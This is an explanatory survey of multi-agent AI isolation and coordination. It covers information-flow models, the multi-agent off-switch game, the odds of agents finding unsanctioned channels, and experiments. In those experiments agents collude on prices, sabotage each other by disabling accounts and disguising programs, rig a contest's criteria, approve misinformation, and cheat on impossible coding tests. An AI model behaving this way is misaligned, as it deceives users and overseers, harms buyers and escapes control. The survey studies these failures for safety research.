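Safety in this sense concerns rights, but an agent can pass on information without passing on any right. If agent A may write to B and B may write to C, A's words can reach C, just as a stranger's words in the chat window could reach payroll through scheduling. Bishop therefore added separate rules for the flow of information. His "pass" rule covers an agent that reads from one place and writes to another. His "post" rule covers a shared mailbox, where one agent writes and another reads. Information can travel along a path of any length by alternating between the two.

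Adding one permission can open many indirect routes between agents. If a hundred agents are arranged in a line and each may write only to the next, the operator has granted 99 permissions. Information can then travel from any agent to all those after it, which makes 4,950 sender-recipient pairs. One more permission, from the last agent back to the first, raises this to 9,900, because every agent can then reach every other. An operator who reviewed that last permission by itself would see what looks like a harmless link between two agents.

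The same problem occurs when a separate authority has approved each part of a network. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) describes how an opponent can pass data improperly through several accredited systems without defeating any one system rated high enough for that flow. The paper gives an algorithm for finding such routes. When the classes of data form a simple ranking, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links, while that of the best earlier method grew with the cube of the number of computers.

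An operator with a complete map can therefore find relays fairly easily, but unsanctioned channels are missing from the map by definition. The map also doesn't show whether B will repeat what it hears. Bishop's model includes the cautious assumption that information flows wherever it can, so it produces warnings about relays that never happen. Lampson's rule was that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Under this rule, the operator must either trust B not to repeat A's messages or place B under the same restrictions as A, for example by using the information-flow labels described earlier.

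### When safe agents make a safe group

Some guarantees survive when an operator connects agents. The limit on a delegation token does, because every step in the chain preserves it, whatever the other agents do. A guarantee about what each agent can do alone is weaker. If the firm relies on no agent being able to both record hours and pay wages, that remains true of each agent after the scheduling and payroll agents start to communicate, but the two can do both together.

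An operator can avoid this gap by stating the requirement for the whole system. Noninterference, a standard definition of this kind, requires that nothing one party does changes what another party observes. The customer-facing agent would have to see the same things whether or not the payroll agent was running. A relay or a covert channel would violate this, because either would change what the agent sees. According to other slides from Purdue University, the older Bell-LaPadula rules, which restrict reading and writing between levels of secrecy, do not stop covert channels, but noninterference may be too strong. It would be too strong for the firm, because a payroll query can delay the scheduling agent and so change when a customer gets an answer.

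Permissions and information are not the only things that can change when agents are combined. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, studied corrigibility, the property of allowing human oversight and shutdown. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. It is corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as either alternative. An agent that is unsure whether its action would be useful has a reason to wait, because the human knows. The human sometimes chooses badly, however, so a sufficiently confident agent prefers to act. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is, the agent is corrigible when

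|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and the profit is the corresponding weighted average. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With *σ* and *β* both set to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. Together they face these expected payoffs, with agent 1's listed first:

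| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, and agent 1 expects that campaign to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting. Both therefore launch without approval, and each expects less than if both had waited.

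Corrigibility carries over to the group when the values of the agents' actions simply add up, because one agent's choice then does not affect the other's comparison. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for two agents and extended the argument to any number. A small departure from additivity can break the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, but running both agents' actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution rises to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

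In the advertising example, each agent prefers waiting alone by a margin of only about 0.01, so a small change could reverse that preference. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper. The agents in the model cannot communicate, so isolation would not have prevented the failure. A permission rule might have, since launching means overriding the manager's off switch. If the launch tool required the manager's signature and the agents could not bypass that requirement, they could no longer launch early.

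### Twenty thousand chances to find a channel

Large numbers of agents change the odds even if each agent is very unlikely to find a way round its isolation. Suppose an operator runs 20,000 agents and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an unsanctioned channel. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86%. On average, two agents succeed. A channel also needs someone at the other end. The chance that at least two agents find one is about 59%, and they would still have to find the same one.

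However, agents built on the same model are not independent. In the extreme case, the 20,000 agents consist of 200 groups of 100 copies, and all the copies in a group succeed or fail together. The chance that any agent discovers the channel falls to about 2%, but a discovery then involves 100 agents at once, so the channel has users at both ends from the start. The average number of agents that succeed is still two. Similarity makes breaches rarer and larger. It also weakens the evidence from a clean record, since 20,000 runs without a breach would be only as informative as 200 independent ones.

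Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers such correlated failures an underestimated risk, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems. He thinks that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. They may influence each other or all react to the same feature of a shared environment.

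Sharing discoveries matters most when a breach requires several of them. Suppose a breach takes two separate discoveries and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each one. A single agent then has a 1 in 100 million chance of making both, so the chance that any of 20,000 isolated agents does so is about 0.02%. If the agents can pool what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance of a breach rises to about 75%. Agents need a channel to pool discoveries, so finding their first channel makes the next breach much more likely.

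Pooling helps less when a single discovery is enough. Anderson cites a comparison by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones, after adjusting for the amount of text they processed. He suggests that an agent searching one piece of code can find a flaw without help, while attacks that link several weaknesses benefit more from coordination.

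### Collusion without messages

Sellers can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages, and economists explain this with a repeated price game. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the market equally. At a high price, the market yields a total profit of *M* per round. Each seller charges the high price as long as everyone else does, but if anyone undercuts it, they all price at cost from then on.

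The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value to a seller of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that keeps to the high price earns *M*/*n* in every round, which is worth

*M*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)).

A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes almost the whole market once, earning nearly *M*, and then earns nothing. Keeping the price high is at least as good if *M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to

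*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Collusion is harder in larger groups because each member's share is smaller, so each has more to gain by taking the whole market. To sustain collusion, three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67, eight need 0.875 and a hundred need 0.99.

The condition does not involve messages, but it depends on sellers seeing each other's prices. If a price cut goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheating seller profits for that long and the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Hiding a cut for two rounds instead of one raises the minimum *δ* to 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be another round. If an operator gave the game a one-in-four chance of ending after each round, *δ* could not exceed 0.75, which is high enough for three sellers but too low for eight. An operator can therefore make collusion harder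 without restricting messages, although delaying price information would also affect agents that use it to adjust to the market.

Sellers may not collude even if they meet the condition. Pricing at cost in every round is also stable, whatever the discount factor, and sellers who can't exchange messages have to find the high price by watching each other. If they know which round is the last, collusion fails, because nobody has a reason to keep the price high in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. The calculation also assumes that each seller maximises its long-run profit, which a language model may not do. Experiments in which AI agents set prices test whether they collude in practice.

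None of these results shows how often real agents will try to get around their isolation. Lampson's channels are available even to programs that never use them, and the access matrix shows which permissions could spread but not how likely they are to. The result of the scale calculation depends largely on the assumed probability of 1 in 10,000. At one in a million, the chance of a discovery among 20,000 independent agents would be about 2%, and at one in a thousand a discovery would be almost certain. Operators can get a realistic figure only by observing agents.

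## Experiments that open, limit or close communication between agents

An experimenter can measure the effect of a communication channel by running the same agents on the same task twice and changing only the channel. But most published experiments also change the agents' instructions, their choice of work or the number of agents, so a difference in results may have several causes.

### Selling with and without a private channel

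Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, a price game, three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, one agent used it in the first round to warn that a price war would hurt everyone and to offer to divide up the market. By the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

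Anthropic also ran the game with no direct channel between the agents, only a public board listing what was for sale. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic counts as collusion. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition had driven prices down to cost. The write-up doesn't give the margin above the wholesale price, which would settle the question. Closing the private channel ended the open agreement but may not have lowered prices. An operator can't easily close the board too, because buyers need to see the prices.

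Other agents have used a private channel just as readily. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied two players in the bluffing game Liar's Bar who had a channel that the other players could not see. The pair exchanged 1,869 messages over 31 games, about 60 per game, and every game contained every kind of collusive message that the paper searched for. The analysis covers only pairs that had already accepted the channel, so it doesn't show how often agents would decline one.

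The agents' prompts also matter. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, compares the goal in the agents' prompts with their measured conduct. Collusion is unprompted if some agents act in their own interest even though the prompt gave all of them a common goal. It is only attempted if the prompt asks for collusion but the agents' conduct barely shows it. Anthropic's price game falls between prompted and unprompted collusion, because nobody told the agents to collude, but they were told to maximise profit and colluding was a good way to do that. An agent with no profit to maximise, such as a payroll agent, might behave differently.

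Training also affects how agents behave towards each other. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A result about collusion may therefore hold only for the model version tested.

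### A written ban compared with fines

If closing the channel doesn't reliably stop collusion, an operator might forbid the collusion itself. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared two ways of doing this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. In each round, a language model decided how much of each product its firm would make, up to 100 units in total. The more the two firms made of a product, the lower its price:

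*P* = *α* − *Q*/*β*,

where *Q* is the total quantity of that product, and *α* and *β* describe demand. The firms could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 30 past rounds of quantities, prices, profits and market shares, and kept notes for itself. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making one product and leaving the other to its rival.

Some specialisation is normal, because a firm makes more of what it can produce cheaply. Suppose *α* is 100 and each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, with the rival's costs reversed. If each firm chooses its most profitable response to the other's output, the cheaper producer supplies 63.6% of each product. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, which gives 0.636² + 0.364² ≈ 0.537. If each product is made by only one firm, the sum is 1, which is 86% higher. Bracale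 Syrnikov and colleagues sorted each run into a tier from 0 to 4 according to how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive level. They placed a run in tier 4, which they call severe, if concentration was more than 80% above that level.

The market ran 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rule. In the second, a notice in the prompt forbade collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions might be monitored, but nothing enforced it. In the third, a program watched the public market data and responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a firm could regain good standing by spreading its production across both products.

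| Regime | Mean tier | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% of runs | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban did not reliably change the mean tier. With two firms run by GPT-5 Mini, the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while with two run by Grok-4 Fast it fell from 3.20 to 2.40. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six combinations of models tested. If sanctions had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%.

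Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* the cost of that sanction and Δ*π* the extra profit from colluding, then a firm interested only in profit has reason to comply when

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

If collusion earned an extra 500 and led to a sanction half the time, the sanction, *S*, would have to cost at least 1,000. A written ban with no enforcement sets *S* to zero. In practice the threat alone was seldom enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

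Two features of the design make the effect of the fines hard to isolate. Firms in the third regime also received a notice every round with their own status, their rival's status and advice to diversify. A version with these notices but no fines would show the effect of the notices alone. The program also sanctioned firms partly for concentration and specialisation, which are the measures the study used to score collusion, so a firm that diversified just enough to avoid a fine automatically scored as less collusive. Average total profit fell from 79,829 without a rule to 66,815 with sanctions, which is consistent with less collusion, but the fines account for part of the drop.

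A permission would have helped little here, because any one choice of quantities is legitimate and only the pattern over many rounds amounts to market division. The failure of the written ban suggests that an instruction in a prompt is weak when breaking it is profitable, but it is not evidence against permissions.

The sanctions in this experiment applied from the start, whereas *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies collusion that has already formed among agents that check each other's work. The agents could not satisfy a verification rule, so they began waiving it together, and they continued after the incentive was gone. Wiping their memories ended the collusion in all three models tested, but it continued in 8 of 9 cases where only one part of the memory was missing. Repairing the channel, which removed the cause of the collusion, ended it in all three models without any monitor. An operator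 who removes the reward for collusion may therefore also have to clear the agents' notes or find out which rule they could not follow.

### Searching for software flaws through a forum

Anthropic tested whether agents do legitimate work better when they cooperate by having them search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. One group had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, an identical prompt and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

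With the model Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. (Tokens here are units for counting a model's text, not the access tokens described earlier.) The forum group found almost 13 times as many flaws, but only about three times as many per token.

The independent agents had instructions to look in each project's core directories, while the forum group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside those directories. Anthropic says the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw when only the core directories are counted.

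| Measure | Forum group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core directories per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The last row is a rough estimate. It counts all the forum group's tokens, including those spent outside the core directories, and the independent agents found only 21 flaws, few enough for chance to affect the estimate. The forum may still have helped. Its users built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to code that looked promising. But they were also free to choose where to search, and independent agents could have that freedom without any contact. To separate the effect of the forum from the effect of that freedom, an experimenter would need a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum.

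The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found 9 that the larger group missed. An operator who wants to find as many flaws as possible might use both methods.

Agents that can communicate may also fail to share the facts that matter. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The evidence that all four had seen favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. After a discussion, groups running the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This suggests that giving one agent all the facts can work better than relying on discussion to bring them out. The result doesn't support isolating agents, since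 an isolated agent would see mostly misleading evidence.

Agents also have to decide which messages to believe. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning it that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Blocking the lying source would have helped, but the operator would first have to identify it.

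In a third test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but most never became part of the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. These agents had largely isolated themselves, even though the forum was open. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had a high acceptance rate.

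Naming one agent chief executive in the prompt made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, attributes this to the agent having the title but no power to cancel work or control a budget. None of the games was any good, so the experiment is better evidence of how the agents divided the work than of how much communication helped them.

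### Sharing a resource without a channel

Agents with no channel between them can still interfere with each other if they depend on the same resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, the agents set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

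This evidence against isolation is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a single run and Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on good practice, but doesn't report a run that used one. A quota for each agent would also have stopped the flood, without any contact between agents.

Who benefits from coordination largely explains why agents did harm by failing to coordinate in the queue but by coordinating in the price game. Taking turns in the queue would have helped both the agents and the operator, while agreement in the price game helped the sellers at the buyers' expense. An operator deciding whether to open a channel therefore has to consider what the agents could gain by using it.

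Anthropic's longest test of this kind gave agents conflicting goals. Three copies of the same model, each on its own machine, had to rewrite one Python program on a fourth machine. One was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. In every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts, shutting down competing processes and disguising their own programs.

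Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: settlement by force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all three agreed on a way to stop; and no settlement.

| Model | How the episodes ended | When they settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens never did |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled, in some cases with an apology and a truce | Mostly within two hours |
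| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, in some cases by a lockout that later gave way to a truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, in some cases after a lockout | Mostly within two hours |

The agents often reached a truce by leaving notes in text files or in the messages attached to code changes. Many of the notes in this unsanctioned channel explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. These truces are a reason to give agents that share a resource some way to communicate. The experiment had no version with a sanctioned channel from the start, so it is hard to tell how much fighting one would have prevented. The agents also had full administrative rights on the shared machine, and removing those rights would have prevented most lockouts whether or not the agents could communicate.

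A truce didn't necessarily give the users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent proposed criteria that it expected to favour Rust, and took care to make them look neutral. The other two agents lost and abandoned their tasks. At most one user could have got the language they asked for, but the agents decided which one without asking any of the users.

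Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the test but gives no details of the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the researchers deliberately created the conflict and granted the administrative rights themselves. The 98% figure therefore describes how one model ended a fight and does not measure how often such fights happen in practice.

### Copies of one model make similar choices

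Isolation is supposed to make agents' decisions independent. Anthropic found many signs that copies of a model choose alike anyway:

- When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Asked to build something impressive, more than half of one group chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself.
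- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

The story title is the clearest evidence that agents can arrive at the same output without contact, because it appeared in separate runs. In the other examples, the agents could have influenced each other. The examples are all striking cases that Anthropic selected, with no human comparison group, so they don't measure how much more alike agents are than people. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

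An operator might try to reduce this similarity by using models from different developers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in their market by pairing GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast with each other. Without a rule, the mixed pairs had a mean collusion tier of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs running the same model. With sanctions, the means were 1.80 and 1.84 respectively. Mixing models did not disrupt collusion, probably because both firms faced the same incentives whatever model they ran. The test covered only two-firm markets. Using different models might still help where the danger is that agents make the same mistake.

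### Organisations of agents compared with single agents

The experiments described so far compared groups with different kinds of contact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of agents with a single agent running the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

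In ten of the twelve tasks, agents had to write a consultancy proposal for situations based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which another lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, agents had to write software. One program was a news recommender that had to attract views, and false stories tended to attract more. The other was a hospital program that had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

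In the consultancy groups, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed the other agents on their contact lists. In the software groups, a project manager assigned work through tickets and the coding agents approved each other's changes. To make the consultancy comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them.

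With the model Opus 4.1, the groups did better on the business goals and worse on ethics, on average across the tasks. For the consultancy proposals, another model graded ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. They also refused more often, and refusals received top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups gave the groups' proposals 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

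Transcripts point to two causes. First, dividing the task left many agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting costs, which they did without considering the effects of the whole plan. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics. Second, some agents raised concerns, but these did not spread. In the consultancy groups, other agents ignored the emails raising concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had objected. In the software groups, reviewers tended to approve whatever they received. One approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

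The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the newer Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in two of the three settings, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than its predecessor both alone and in groups, but the gap between single agents and groups stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini showed no consistent gap. Single agents running GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, and GPT-5 Mini had trouble following the email format, which made its groups less effective. An operator therefore can't assume that a group will behave either worse than its members or as well as they do.

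A group differs from a single agent in its roles and division of work as well as its messages, so these experiments don't show the effect of communication alone. Shen and colleagues did vary the contact lists, along with size (3 to 16 agents), roles and hierarchy, across 90 versions of the consultancy. Changing who could email whom had little effect on the scores.

The narrow jobs are a more serious problem for isolation, because need-to-know rules are designed to produce them. An agent that sees only the salary file can leak less than one that sees the whole business, but it is also less likely to notice that the business is doing something wrong. Sending every agent the full brief would make this easier to notice, but would also reveal information that the rules exist to withhold.

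## Experiments with idle and blocked agents

Need-to-know rules also reduce what agents are allowed to do. Agents that break out of isolation may do so because inactivity itself drives them to seek contact. But "inactivity" can mean four different conditions, and results for one may not apply to the others.

### Four kinds of inactivity

| Condition | Example from the firm | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
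| No task | The payroll agent has paid October's wages and keeps running | A new task, or a person switching it off |
| No permitted action | Employee 212's hours are missing and the broker refuses the query | A new permission, a person's help, or a way round the rule |
| Unsolvable task | The agent must make the wages add up to two different totals | A corrected task, or a false result |
| No contact | The agent has all the hours and salaries and works alone | A channel, although the agent may not need one |

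These conditions can change a language model's output because they put different text in its context. An agent without a task has no goal to measure progress against, so its output depends mainly on its prompt and training. An agent with a task but no permitted action has a goal and a refusal in its context, and getting around the rule would bring it closer to the goal. A new permission would let that agent proceed, but it wouldn't help an agent whose task has no solution. An agent that has no contact with other agents may be fully busy, like the independent agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws, and has a reason to look for a partner only if a partner could help.

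A waiting agent can also be completely inactive, because a model produces output only when the surrounding software calls it. *The Agent Board* (2026), a design for coordinating agents through a shared task list, relies on this. A blocked agent has no running process, open connection or model call in progress. The software keeps only the agent's history and a list of the tasks it is watching. When one of those tasks changes, the software starts a new turn, and the agent uses a note it wrote earlier to continue. An agent can wait a month this way using only storage, and it cannot look for contact in the meantime. The inactivity explanation therefore applies only to agents that the software keeps calling.

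### Agents without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without giving them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its closing note from one cycle became the input to the next. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but didn't start conversations. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on themselves, and philosophising about their own nature.

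| Model | Pattern (number of runs) | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Self-experiments (2), philosophy (1) | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | Philosophy (3) | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy (2), self-experiments (1) | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | Projects (3) | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | One run of each | 2.0 |
| o3 | Projects (3) | 0.7 |

One o3 agent designed a new search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs in the program. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes.

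Inactivity alone cannot explain why Sonnet 4 sent almost 12 times as many messages as o3, since all six models were equally idle. The prompt probably contributed to the messages, because it told the agents that they could write to the operator and had to choose for themselves what to explore. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible source of the agents' behaviour.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. But the agents could do little else and had no other agents to contact, so the study could not show whether idle agents use unsanctioned channels. It also had no comparison group of busy agents.

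Szeider then asked each model to rate how much subjective experience the agents had, from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own runs a 1, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs 8.3 on average. The same run could receive anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so the ratings cannot establish whether an idle agent is bored.

### Agents left to talk to each other

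Anthropic has also connected two copies of the same model and let them talk without a set topic. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the early experiments describes conversations that turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then gratitude, and finally something like spiritual bliss. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* claims that about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4 end this way.

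*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an independent summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, gives a more detailed count. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, varying the wording of an instruction such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the most common main topic for both Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). These figures don't directly contradict the claim of 100%, because they measure the main topic of each conversation and not how it ended.

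Newer models behave differently. Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in loops about being unable to conclude. The set-up may explain some of these loops, because the software kept the two copies connected for 30 turns even if they had nothing left to discuss.

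*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the spiritual pattern in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all four reached it in the first half of the conversation. Not all models change in the same direction over long conversations. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a measure of neutral tone fell from 0.41 early in conversations to 0.23 late for Gemini Flash Lite, but rose from 0.66 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1.

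Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a slight bias grows because each copy builds on the other's output. If 3% of the first message concerned spirituality and every reply multiplied that share by 1.1, it would pass half after 30 replies. A second agent may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models made similar claims about consciousness when a simple prompt directed a single copy to attend to its own processing.

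These conversations are poor evidence that idle agents seek contact, because the researchers connected the copies from the start. In another test, somebody repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi". According to *Overview*, also from the independent summary, the model wrote serial stories with themes of loneliness. This is also poor evidence, because the model was receiving messages throughout and a story about loneliness doesn't show that the model was lonely.

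### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

Blocked agents still have a goal, so researchers can measure whether they break rules to reach it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automated tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. Agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected value and 54% when two tests contradicted each other.

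On short programming problems, the wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often agents cheated. Under one prompt, agents had to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so cheating might have been an attempt to obey. However, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests. With an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

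On the large projects with contradictory tests, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It fell much less for Opus 4.1, which had cheated 50% of the time. Allowing several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%. Making the tests read-only prevented only some of the cheating. Hiding the tests almost eliminated it, but agents then did worse on tasks they could solve honestly.

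Anthropic has since run its own impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, from the summary already mentioned, and All Things How, a technology site, give these cheating rates:

| Model | No instruction against cheating | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 was no better than its predecessor, but it followed the instruction much more often. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 attempts, so small differences may be due to chance. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, however, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

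Agents can cheat even when they aren't blocked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on ordinary software tasks.

### Stopping, asking, waiting or breaking the rule

Unlike the incorrect tests in *ImpossibleBench*, a rule that blocks an agent at work may be there for a good reason. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. In each one, the agent could fully meet a user's request only by breaking a rule, for example by paying out a grant with one of two required signatures missing. Everyone who could approve an exception was away and the agent had no way to ask staff, so to follow the rules it had to leave the task unfinished and report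 back. Because the tools didn't fully enforce the rules, the benchmark mainly tests compliance, not permissions.

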